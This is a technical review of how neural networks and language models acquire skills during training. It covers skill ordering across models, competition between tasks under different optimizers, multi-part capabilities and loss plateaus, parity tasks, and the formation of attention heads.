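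The reply is reasonable for tasks that a model never does well, where the relative threshold mostly picks up noise. But a fixed threshold confuses when a model learns a task with how well it eventually does it. A task that tops out at 82% will cross an 80% line late even if nearly all the learning happened early. Relative thresholds remove this effect. They also remove the tie for last place among tasks that never reach the fixed threshold, because every model reaches 80% of its own best at some point. So some of the drop from about .8 to .5 probably comes from losing agreement that had nothing to do with order. Repeating the relative analysis on only the tasks that both models eventually do well would show how much.

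The closest thing to an independent replication is *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, August 2026), which trained four models of 254 million weights on about 100 billion tokens of the same English text and tested them on part of Liu's task suite. One model started from random weights. The others had first trained on formal logic, nested brackets, or procedures such as sorting. The logic model reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens than the model that started from random weights, but the two still learned the tasks in a similar order, with a correlation of .80.

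Across all six pairs, the correlations ranged from .56 to .90, in line with Liu's figures, but each was computed from only 10 to 15 tasks and one main training run per model. With 15 tasks, an observed correlation of .56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from near zero to above .8. The four models also shared an architecture and training text, so the comparison is better evidence about whether the order holds across different initializations than about whether it holds across different data.

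### Do composites come after their components?

Liu and colleagues checked 76 cases. In 54 of them (about 71%), the composite came no earlier than its components. In 19 it came before one component, and in 3 before both. The first part of the hypothesis therefore holds as a tendency.

Ties count as successes here, and the checkpoints are far enough apart to produce many of them. Liu and colleagues give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. If a model learns a component and a composite 10 billion tokens apart, it will often seem to have learned them at the same time. Some tests are also very short. The basic arithmetic test has ten questions, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a 38% chance of getting at least eight right, so a lucky score at one checkpoint can make it seem that the model learned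 a skill earlier than it did.

In Wang's reanalysis, components came no later than their composites in 63% to 69% of comparisons. When Wang left out the ties, the component came first in only 25% to 28%. Taken at face value, the second result would mean that models usually learn a composite before its components.

Most of the reversals are probably artifacts of the tests. At one checkpoint, an OLMo-2 model scored 81% on taking a first letter and capitalising it, but only 7% on taking a first letter. The model could not have scored 81% if the composite required the skill that the simple test measures. Wang traces such reversals to simple tasks that require a stricter answer format than the composites built from them. All three cases in which Liu and colleagues found a composite ahead of both components also involve the first-letter task.

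Wang also found six composites that were identical to one of their components. For example, forming a plural and then lowercasing it gives the same answers as forming the plural, because the plurals are already in lower case. These six account for 14 of the 46 links between components and composites in Wang's main analysis, and any order within them is noise.

### Order without dependence

Better tests would still leave the arithmetical problem that section 1 mentioned. Suppose that a composite has two components, that the model gets each right with probability $p$, and that it gets the composite right whenever it gets both right. Its accuracy on the composite is then $p^2$, and at a threshold of 80%

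$$p^2 \ge 0.8 \quad \text{only when} \quad p \ge \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89.$$

The components pass the threshold at $p = 0.80$ and the composite at $p \approx 0.89$. If $p$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 400 billion tokens, the components pass at 320 billion and the composite at about 358 billion. With checkpoints every 50 billion tokens, an experimenter would first see the components pass at 350 billion and the composite at 400 billion, which is the predicted order. This order appears even though learning one skill never depended on learning another. The model didn't have to learn the composite, because from the first step it could do it as well as its two components allowed.

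Lower thresholds make the gap wider. With a threshold of 50%, the components reach it at 200 billion tokens and the composite at about 283 billion. Longer chains also widen the gap. With three components and a threshold of 80%, each component has to reach about 93% before the composite reaches 80%.

One way to separate this artefact from real learning is to compare the composite score with the product of the component scores at every checkpoint. If a model forms plurals 90% of the time and capitalises 90% of the time, we would expect about 81% on the composite. A score of 30% would show that the model still had to learn how to combine the steps. Only the formation test from section 1 can determine whether the components are prerequisites, and none of these studies included it.

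Wang did test in another way whether components are special. If dependence fixes the order, models should agree more often on whether a composite comes before or after its own components than on whether it comes before or after unrelated simple tasks. Wang compared the two kinds of pair for the same composites, using the area under each learning curve to decide which task came earlier. Models agreed on 91% of the pairs with components and 86% of the pairs with unrelated tasks.

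When every composite counted equally, the advantage shrank to 3 percentage points, and resampling the composites gave a range from about −4 to +9. When tasks were instead dated by the steepest rise in their curves, agreement was lower for components than for unrelated tasks. With four models and noisy tests, we can't rule out a real effect. But most of the agreement appears whether or not the simple task is part of the composite, as we would expect if models mainly share a ranking from easy to hard.

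### Predicting a learning curve from inside the model

The third part of the hypothesis uses the model's internal activity. For each task, Liu and colleagues gave the model prompts with worked examples, kept only those it answered correctly, and averaged its internal activity at the last token. This gives one vector per task. They then hid the learning curve of one composite and tried to reconstruct it from the curves of the other tasks, giving more influence to tasks with nearby vectors. The predicted accuracy at training step $t$ is

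$$\hat{a}(t) = k^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y_t$$

where $y_t$ lists the other tasks' accuracies at that step, $K$ holds the similarities among their vectors, $k$ holds their similarities to the hidden task, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that limits overfitting.

Across nine models and 26 composites, the average $R^2$ for each model was between .68 and .84, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points of accuracy. For OLMo-2 7B, the predicted curve for translating French into English and capitalising the result was almost exact, with an $R^2$ of .99. The prediction for translating English into French and capitalising the result was much less accurate, with an $R^2$ of .51.

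Using only simple tasks as the basis raised the average error in every model, from about 11 to 24 points. Liu and colleagues call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that composites share something their components lack. The average $R^2$ fell much less, from about .75 to .69. Their $R^2$ is a squared correlation, so it can be high when a predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong level. The simple tasks apparently help predict when a composite improves, but not how good the model becomes at it.

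Most learning curves rise, so almost any two of them correlate, and a high $R^2$ is weaker evidence than it seems. A stricter test would use the average curve of the other composites as a baseline, which can be calculated without vectors.

The method estimates the hidden task's score at step $t$ from the other tasks' scores at the same step, so it can't use results at 300 billion tokens to forecast the score at 600 billion. It also needs examples that the model already answers correctly, which don't exist for a capability that has yet to appear. It could still save evaluation work by estimating the learning curves of tasks that nobody tested during training.

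### Counting the training saved

A different approach ignores the natural order of learning and asks whether practising one skill makes another cheaper to learn. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, turned this into a definition. Let $N_j(S)$ be the amount of data a model needs to reach a target loss on skill $j$ when the data come in equal parts from the skills in $S$. Skill $i$ is a prerequisite of skill $j$ if

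$$N_j(\{i, j\}) \le N_j(\{j\}).$$

This test is demanding in one respect, because the total must not go up even though half of the mixed data is about the other skill. In the terms of section 1, it is a head-start test, not a test of formation.

The clearest example uses puzzles in which each letter stands for 0 or 1. Each clause either gives a letter's value directly or sets it equal or opposite to another letter's. The clauses form a chain, so finding the third letter's value requires working out the first two. A model with 125 million weights reached the target loss on third letters in 35.9% fewer steps when trained equally on first, second and third letters than when trained only on third letters. Only a third of the mixed examples were about third letters, so mixed training needed about a fifth as many third-letter examples as training on third letters alone.

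In the same test on three-digit addition, the model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit. By this definition, the tens digit is a prerequisite of the ones digit, even though in the arithmetic the dependence runs only the other way, since the tens digit can depend on a carry from the ones. Perhaps both skills use a shared ability to add two digits, and more varied practice trains that ability faster.

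The definition also allows two skills to be prerequisites of each other. Chen, Roberts and colleagues graphed the links between skills in three datasets. When they treated the instruction types in one dataset as skills, 97.4% of all possible links were present, so nearly every pair of skills helped each other. For sources of legal text, 3.9% of the links were present, and for the task categories of a third dataset, 42.7%. They treat a full or empty graph as having no meaningful order. Whether an order exists thus depends partly on how the experimenter divides the data into skills.

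These links are still useful for choosing training data. When a method used them to choose the mix of sources, a 3-billion-parameter model was more accurate after 1 billion extra training tokens than it was after 3 billion with the sources sampled equally.

In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026), a network learned a compound rule much faster after practising its component rules, while practising only unrelated rules generally slowed it down. Reversing the order of the components could also change the benefit considerably. General practice alone would not explain these results, but like those in *Skill-it!*, they show only that learning some skills first can give a head start on others.

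### The same phases in different architectures

If models learn skills in the same order but the skills don't depend strongly on each other, something else has to explain the shared order. The most obvious candidate is the training task, since every language model predicts the next token of largely similar human text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. These included transformers as well as Mamba and RWKV models, which carry a running memory through the text instead of using attention.

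They tried to reproduce each model's word predictions from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words (its 5-gram probability), and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it.

Every model went through the same phases. Its predictions first moved towards raw word frequency, so that common words became likely regardless of context. Then the influence of frequency fell while that of the 5-gram probability rose, and finally both levelled off. When the influence of frequency peaked, the three quantities together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. That share later fell, which suggests that the largest models had begun to use more complex cues, but even in those models it stayed above half.

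The timing of the phases was less regular than their order. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models entered them later. A forecaster could therefore rely more safely on the order of the phases than on their timing.

In the closest comparison, Michaelov and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, with six seeds of each. From step 80 onward, the word probabilities of any two models correlated at .93 or more, even across architectures. The Mamba and RWKV models were small and saw only about 2 billion tokens, so they may differ from transformers later in training.

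These phases concern the statistics of words, not skills such as translation or arithmetic. They do show that networks can learn in the same order without sharing circuits, because a model without attention has no previous-token heads or induction heads. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the decisive influence on this order. Word frequencies are simple to learn and improve every prediction a little, whereas any particular five-word sequence is rare. A network would learn the frequencies first even if they didn't help it learn the sequences.

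## Can skills be learned in sequence without depending on one another?

A network can learn two unrelated tasks one after the other, with the second starting to improve quickly just as the first finishes. This can happen because one task is more common than the other, even though the first looks like a prerequisite for the second. A rare task contributes less to the gradient, so it takes longer to learn. Some training algorithms also use nearly all of each step on the task with the largest gradient, so the others improve little until that task is learned.

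Removing the earlier task from the training data is the best way to tell this competition from dependence. The network should then learn the later task sooner if the two only compete, but late or never if the later task depends on the earlier one.

### Skills on separate clocks

The overall loss of a language model falls smoothly as training data or model size grows, yet particular abilities appear abruptly. To reconcile the two, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that knowledge comes in discrete units called quanta, which a model has either learned or not. Networks learn the quanta that reduce the loss most first, and the frequencies with which quanta are useful follow a power law. If the $k$-th quantum helps with a share $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of predictions, a network that has learned the first $n$ has a remaining loss of

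$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} p_k \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, learning ten times as many quanta cuts the remaining loss to about 40% of its previous value. The network learns each quantum abruptly, but most quanta affect so few predictions that the total loss curve looks smooth.

In this account, quanta don't depend on one another. If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the frequencies alone determine the order in which quanta are learned.

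Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a task called multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of bits, in which 500 control bits specify which of 500 subtasks to do. Each subtask is to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits, out of another 100, is odd. The network has to learn which three bits matter, and solving one subtask does not give the answer to another. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, for reasons given in section 5. The drops came roughly in order of how frequent the subtasks were, and the average loss fell smoothly.

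Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured this smoothing with 64 similar subtasks. The fall in average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on a typical subtask. The rank correlation between a subtask's frequency and the time the network took to learn it was −0.80, so even here frequency did not completely determine the order.

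The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that the loss fell abruptly at one size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. They borrowed terms from genetics to call the first kind of prediction monogenic (relying on one quantum) and the second polygenic (relying on several). But they acknowledge that learning may be gradual, with no discrete units. They also say that it might make more sense to arrange the quanta in a dependency graph. Liu and colleagues pointed out the lack of such a graph when they proposed the implicit curriculum hypothesis.

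### A model that predicts five jumps from one

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, wrote down equations for learning multitask parity. Their model gives each skill a strength equal to the product of two learned numbers, which imitates a network with two layers. Only one skill is active on any input, so the equation for one skill does not contain the strength of any other. With unlimited data, the learned fraction of skill $k$ at time $t$ is

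$$r_k(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{r_k(0)} - 1\right) e^{-2\eta p_k S t}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $S$ is the size of the correct output. The curve is S-shaped, with a slow start and then a rapid rise. Frequency and time appear only as the product $p_k t$, so a skill that is ten times rarer follows the same curve ten times more slowly.

A real network must also learn which bits matter, while the model's skills have this information built in. Nam and colleagues accounted for this difference with one extra constant, which they set using a network trained on a single skill. The model then predicted when each of five skills would emerge in a two-layer network, even though the most frequent skill was about 13 times as common as the rarest. The real network took longer to finish learning each skill than the model predicted, because its neurons learned at different rates.

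This is a successful forecast of several jumps without any prerequisites or precursors. But it relied on knowing the frequency of every skill and on all the skills being equally difficult. For natural text, we don't know the frequencies or whether the skills are equally difficult. The prediction that a task ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn also depends on training the two-layer network with plain gradient descent.

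### The Domino effect

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two independent parity tasks with frequencies of 1 and 0.1. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, and the network began improving rapidly on it when it had finished learning the common one. They called this the Domino effect.

The network learned with Adam, an optimizer common in language model training, which adjusts each weight's step based on the recent size of its gradient. The cause is easier to see in sign-based gradient descent, a special case of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only for the direction.

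Suppose a network has two weights, and the common task improves when both rise, while the rare task improves when the first rises and the second falls. The numbers below show how strongly each task pushes each weight.

| Stage of training | Common task | Rare task | Sum | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +0.9, +0.9 | +0.1, −0.1 | +1.0, +0.8 | +, + |
| Common task nearly learned | +0.05, +0.05 | +0.1, −0.1 | +0.15, −0.05 | +, − |

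Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the sum. At the start, the first weight rises slightly more than the second, and this difference is progress on the rare task. The progress is slow because the push is small, but the common task doesn't interfere with it.

Sign-based gradient descent raises both weights equally at the start, so the rare task makes no progress. Once the common task's gradient falls below 0.1, the signs change and the rare task improves at full speed. The tasks take about the same time, one after the other, so the rare task finishes in about twice the time the common one does.

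*Physics of Skill Learning* extends this to many weights with the Geometry model, which represents each skill as a direction in weight space and its level as how far the weights have moved in that direction. With two perpendicular directions in 1,000 dimensions, the delay under plain gradient descent grew in proportion to the rarity of the second task. Under sign-based descent, the ratio of the learning times levelled off at 2. Adam fell in between and did not reliably produce the Domino effect in this model. The model therefore explains the effect most clearly for sign-based descent, which the original experiment didn't use.

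The explanation also requires the tasks to share weights. If each task in the example had its own weight, both weights would move at full speed from the start. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this with a network that had to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99% of the time. In an ordinary network, the number that was usually zero took at least twice as long to learn as the other in nearly all of 100 runs. When they split the network into separate halves, one for each number, both took about equally long in most runs.

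The optimizer also affects how well language models learn rare words. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model and grouped words by how common they were. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group. In a smaller test, sign-based descent behaved much like Adam. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a skill ten times rarer will take a language model ten times as long to learn.

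### The Resource model

The Geometry model still tracks every weight. The Resource model replaces the weights with a limited supply of learning, which the tasks share according to the size of their gradients. Let $u_i$ be the part of task $i$ that the network has yet to learn, so that it falls from 1 to 0. Then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta_{\text{eff}} \, \frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

where $\eta_{\text{eff}}$ is the overall speed of learning and $N_0$ represents learning lost to noise and similar causes. A task's share depends on its frequency and on how much of it remains, so finishing one task frees the supply for others.

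Suppose that there are two tasks, nothing is lost ($N_0 = 0$), and either task alone would take one unit of time. If the frequencies are 1 and 0.1, the rare task begins with 9% of the supply. By the time the network has learned 99% of the common task, the rare task's share has risen to 86%. Solving the equation gives these times to learn 99% of each task:

| Frequency of the rare task | Common task | Rare task | Ratio | Ratio under plain gradient descent |
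|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 1.99 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.99 | 1.9 | 100 |

Making the rare task ten times rarer doesn't delay it, because it gets the whole supply once the common task is finished. Losses make frequency matter again. With $N_0 = 0.02$, the ratio in the first row becomes 2.0, close to the original experiment, but the ratio in the second becomes about 10. $N_0$ comes from fitting the model to observed learning curves, so agreement with a single ratio is weak support for the model.

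The Domino model is the extreme case, with no losses and each task far rarer than the one before. The network then learns strictly one task at a time and spends equal time on each. Given five tasks, each ten times rarer than the last, it finishes the fifth after five units of time. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the fifth would take 10,000 times as long as the first. The order is the same either way, so order alone can't distinguish the two accounts. On multitask parity with the best-performing Adam settings, the loss tended to fall at a rate between the two predictions.

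### When one task really helps another

*Physics of Skill Learning* also examines tasks that do depend on each other. A network learned the parities of two separate pairs of bits and the parity of all four bits, with all three tasks equally common. The four-bit parity follows from the other two, and the network began to learn it just after reaching perfect accuracy on both.

Competition could also explain this, because parities of more bits start with weaker gradients. As a control, Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced the four-bit task with a parity of four different bits, which was just as hard but unrelated to the other two tasks. The network learned this task much later. The overlap with the shorter tasks therefore gave the network a head start, in the sense of section 1, but the experiment doesn't show that the four-bit task was impossible to learn without them.

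The two learning curves also had different shapes. Performance on the dependent task rose steeply as soon as the network had learned the shorter tasks, while performance on the unrelated task improved slowly for a long time and then accelerated. The researchers had to raise the unrelated task's weight by hand from 0.0045 to 0.08 after 2,000 steps to reproduce this acceleration in the Resource model. They attribute the acceleration to the gradients of parity tasks, which start small and grow as the network approaches a solution. So a sudden rise after a long delay is not by itself evidence of dependence.

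For the dependent task, they multiplied the rate of learning by a gate:

$$B(u_1, u_2) = (1-u_1)^\gamma (1-u_2)^\gamma$$

The gate is closed when the network has learned neither of the shorter tasks and open when it has learned both. The paper gives $\gamma = 0.01$, but with that exponent the gate would be 91% open once the network had learned 1% of each task. A clear delay needs a much larger exponent. With $\gamma = 10$, for example, the gate is only 12% open when both tasks are 90% learned.

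### Telling competition from dependence

Suppose that a network normally learns task A before task B. The three explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the training:

| Change | Separate clocks | Competition | B needs A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make B much more common than A | B can come first | B can come first | A still comes first |
| Remove A from the data | No effect on B | B comes sooner | B comes late or never |
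| Supply A already learned | No effect on B | B comes sooner | B comes sooner |

Minniti and colleagues varied the frequencies in a set of parent and child tasks. Each child's answer combined its parent's answer with a new parity, so the child task included the parent task by design. They compared 96 pairs across three seeds.

| How many times as common the child was | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
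|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

Most parents were therefore not strict prerequisites. The results at 1.1 don't show that the parents helped either, because the children were harder and the network might have learned them later anyway. Minniti and colleagues suggest that the network built on the parent when it was available early and learned the child directly when the child was common enough. If so, whether one task is a prerequisite of another can depend on the mix of training data.

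In their theory, the time to learn a skill is proportional to $\kappa/p$, where $p$ is the skill's frequency and $\kappa$ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. Learning a helpful skill first lowers $\kappa$, but a high enough frequency can outweigh that advantage.

The clearest experiment on removing component tasks is in *On the creation of narrow AI* by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), who trained networks on four parities of four bits each and on a composite parity of all 16 bits. With the four components in the data, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite, most of them within 200 million examples. Without the components, none of the 40 learned it within 2 billion examples. If the tasks had been competing for training, removing the components should have made the composite easier to learn, because every example was then about it.

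The benefit may not come entirely from reusing the components' answers. When the components were in the data, networks with a single hidden layer still learned the composite in 19 of 40 runs, even though they have no later hidden layer to combine those answers. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark describe the task as fairly contrived and leave open how often real tasks behave this way.

*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on addition failed to learn any of the lower digits when the thousands digits in the training answers were random. The lower digits of a sum don't depend on the thousands digit, so this could be a surprising dependence in learning. But random answers also keep adding noise to the gradient, and *Physics of Skill Learning* found that noise increases the wasted learning $N_0$. Leaving the thousands digit out of the loss would be a cleaner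 test because it would remove the task without adding this noise.

Starting training with A already learned doesn't, by itself, show whether B depends on A or only competes with it. In the Resource model with no losses, this cuts the time to learn 99% of an independent task B from 1.99 to 0.99, because A no longer uses any of the supply. An experimenter who saw only this result might conclude that B needed A. Removing A from the data would reveal the mistake, because it would speed up B by exactly the same amount.

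In language models, the closest thing to a removal test is an experiment by Şahin and colleagues that suppressed most copying. The few-shot abilities did not arrive late, as they would have if they strictly depended on copying. They also did not arrive clearly sooner, as they would have if they competed strongly with it.

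## Why can the loss stay flat while the parts of a capability form?

The loss can stay flat because a capability often depends on the product of its parts. While most parts are weak, improving any one of them hardly changes the network's output, so training strengthens each part only slowly. Once the parts are strong enough to speed up each other's growth, performance jumps. The plateau is much shorter if the network has already learned most of the parts because they were useful for something else.

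A network can therefore be changing internally while its loss stays flat. In some experiments, researchers measured steady internal progress well before the jump. In others, the most natural measurements also stayed flat until the jump, so they would have given no warning.

### A capability made of several parts

The toy model in section 2 had an output equal to the product of three learned numbers. Suppose there are $k$ numbers, $a_1$ to $a_k$, with product $P$ and loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-P)^2$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each number changes at the rate

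$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = (1-P)\prod_{j \ne i} a_j$$

If all the parts start at 0.01, they stay equal, and the rate for each is $a^{k-1}(1-a^k)$. Solving this equation gives the time until the product reaches one half:

| Number of parts | Rate of growth at the start | Time until the product reaches 0.5 | Share of that time with the product below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.7 | none |
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 50% |
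| 3 | 0.0001 | 99 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 5,000 | 99.9% |

Each part at first grows in proportion to its size when there are two parts, but in proportion to the square of its size when there are three. With three parts, $1/a$, where $a$ is the size of each part, therefore starts at 100 and falls by about 1 per unit of time. At time 50, each part has only doubled, to 0.02. At time 95, each part is 20 times its starting size, but the loss has fallen only from 0.500 to 0.492. Nearly all the improvement comes in the few units of time after that.

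If another task has already trained some parts of a four-part capability and holds them at 1, the wait drops from 5,000 to 99 with one part in place, to 4.6 with two, and to 0.7 with three. Previous-token heads may be a real example of such a part, since they can help join the pieces of a word before any induction head uses them.

In this model it doesn't matter which parts the other task supplies. The capability itself also can't push one part far ahead of the others, because the square of every part grows at the same rate:

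$$\frac{d(a_i^2)}{dt} = 2P(1-P)$$

If one part regularly appears long before the rest, either it helped reduce the loss on other training data or it is easier to learn in a way the model leaves out. We may therefore learn more from an early part about the rest of the training data than about the capability that later uses it.

The model also shows why an experiment can make a helpful part look strictly necessary. If training stops at time 1,000, the four-part capability appears only when something else supplies a part, even though the network would eventually have learned all four on its own. The wait also depends heavily on the parts' starting size. For $k > 2$ parts starting at size $\epsilon$, it is about $1/((k-2)\epsilon^{k-2})$, so starting four parts at 0.1 instead of 0.01 cuts it from 5,000 to 50. Geneticists study a similar problem when they calculate how long a trait that needs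 several mutations takes to appear (section 7).

### Hidden progress on parity

Real networks have to find the parts, and the parity tasks from section 4 show that they can do this without visibly improving. If each bit is +1 or −1, the parity of $k$ bits is their product. A network that has found three of four relevant bits still does no better than chance, because the fourth bit reverses the answer half the time. This is why the loss on each parity subtask stayed flat before it dropped.

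In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits hidden among 10 to 30. Nearly all of them showed a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error. Training did not seem to be searching at random for the right bits, because a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million runs did. Repeated runs from the same starting weights also took similar times, even though they saw different random examples.

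From the first step, training pushes the relevant weights harder, on average, than the others. Barak and colleagues demonstrated this for a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. If four of 51 input bits matter, their analysis gives an average push of about 0.0011 on each of the four relevant weights and about 0.00007 on each of the others, a ratio of about 16. But the push from any single example is either 0 or 1 in size, with a sign that varies, so the average stands out from this noise only after several hundred thousand examples.

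This progress is measurable. During the plateau, the weights moved gradually farther from their starting values, in a way that distinguished learning from training on random labels.

Barak and colleagues also proved that a plateau occurs in a network close to the toy model, one that multiplies $k$ linear functions, each of which reads its own share of the input bits. When $k$ is at least three, the error under gradient flow stays at or above 49% for nearly all the time before success. The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In two of their wider networks, whose neurons raise their input to the $k$-th power, the error fell steadily from the start on the same kind of task.

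### Targets with and without a staircase

Some tasks contain simpler patterns that lead the network towards the complex ones. Compare two functions of four bits, $z_1$ to $z_4$, hidden among $d$ input bits:

$$h_1 = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4, \qquad h_2 = z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

$h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same four bits and include the same four-bit term. In $h_1$, the first bit alone is correlated with the answer, so the network quickly learns to respond to it. It can then use the $z_1z_2$ term to learn the second bit, and learn the third and fourth in the same way. In $h_2$, no smaller term helps, so the network has to find all four bits at once. The initial signal for each bit is on the order of $d^{-3/2}$, or about 0.001 when $d$ is 100.

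Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with a quantity called the leap. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make that largest number as small as possible. Abbe et al. conjecture that a network that sees each example once needs on the order of $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

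| Target | Leap | Order of steps | With $d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1 | $d$ | 100 |
| $z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 2 | $d$ | 100 |
| $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 4 | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 |

The last column leaves out constants, so only the ratios between its entries are meaningful. As in the toy model, learning two things together takes little longer than learning one, but the training time rises steeply from the third onward. Removing the lower terms from $h_1$ multiplies the training time by about 10,000, so in a run of ordinary length the lower terms would act as prerequisites for the four-bit term.

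Abbe and colleagues illustrated the idea with a target whose terms contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 bits. The error fell in four stages, and the lengths of the plateaus roughly matched the number of new bits at each stage. They proved the conjecture only for certain targets with normally distributed inputs and for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. The simplest case has firmer support, since *The merged-staircase property* (2022) proved that a leap of 1 is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer network to learn such a target from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

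The leap also helps explain the composite parity experiment in section 4, where networks learned a 16-bit parity only if the training data included its four-bit components. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four component parities and the second combines them. This would turn a 16-bit problem into a four-bit one. Networks with two hidden layers did learn the composite much faster than networks with one.

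Networks with one hidden layer may still have benefited because the components let them find the 16 relevant bits, out of 64, four at a time. The formula gives about $64^3$ (260,000) steps for a leap of 4 and $64^{15}$ (about $10^{27}$) for a leap of 16. These numbers are only a rough guide because the experiment differs from the setting the formula describes. Still, the training budget of 2 billion examples is far above the first and far below the second.

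### Why attention heads can form one at a time

The toy model stalls near the point where every part is zero. This point is a saddle, where the slope is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Larger networks can pass close to several saddles in turn, and the loss plateaus near each one.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain where these saddles come from. Wherever a small network would stop improving, a larger network of the same design has a point with zero slope where it computes the same thing as the small one. In many cases this point is a saddle. The larger network can therefore spend a plateau behaving like the best network with one unit, which can be a neuron or an attention head, then behave like a network with two units, and so on.

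Their analysis of a simplified attention layer corresponds to the toy model with three parts, because a head's output depends on the product of its query, key and value weights. When heads grow in proportion to the square of their size, a small initial lead becomes a large one. Suppose two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008. When the first reaches 1, the second is still at about 0.04. If both had grown at the same fixed percentage rate, the second would be at 0.8.

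The heads therefore form one after another even though none depends on an earlier one, and chance differences in the starting weights determine which comes first. Zhang and colleagues predicted that adding heads would shorten the plateaus, because the leading heads would start closer together, and their simulations confirmed this. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect, as they also predicted. In a linear network, the data determine the order, because patterns with a stronger link between input and output grow faster. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) finds that the wait at each such saddle grows only with the logarithm of $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the starting size. The two-part toy model behaves the same way.

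In some cases the architecture prevents one part from developing until another has. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) studies an attention model with very small starting weights. In the first stage, the query and key weights stay near their starting size because the main term in their gradient is zero, while other weights grow and become organised. This is closer to a prerequisite than the race between heads is, because the early growth of the other weights can give the query and key weights a usable gradient.

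These theories apply best to simple settings. Zhang and colleagues analysed growth only in two-layer networks. Large random starting weights generally remove the plateaus. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) cautions that in larger networks, movement between saddles becomes mixed with noisy effects involving many weights at once.

### Two plateaus in transformers

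Experiments on small transformers show that the same measurement can detect progress on one task and miss it on another. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained networks on a task much like the one Singh and colleagues used. The prompt contained eight labelled items before the final one, with 32 possible labels.

Before the jump, accuracy rose slowly as the network learned to answer with one of the labels in the prompt. Guessing among 8 labels instead of 32 raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. The attention patterns of the previous-token head and the induction head appeared only at the jump, so tracking them would have given no warning.

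Two other things did change during the slow phase. The network's answers increasingly came from the prompt, and attention from the final item to the labels increased in general. Reddy tested whether either change mattered for the jump. The jump still occurred in a reduced model that couldn't favour labels over items in this general way. Reddy then removed the slow phase by making every prompt contain all the possible labels exactly once, so choosing a label from the prompt was no better than guessing. Only two of six runs learned the task, and the other four settled on a worse solution.

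Reddy's explanation is that the output layer has to grow before the attention layers get a useful push. With $L$ possible labels and $N$ in the prompt, the initial slope for the strength of the output layer has size

$$\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)}$$

This is 0.044 in the original task and zero when the prompt contains every label. An easy, mediocre strategy thus trains a part that the better strategy also needs, as in the toy model. The intervention is an imperfect removal test because it also reduced the number of labels, which changed the task. But it suggests that the slow phase helped the circuit form and did not merely come before it.

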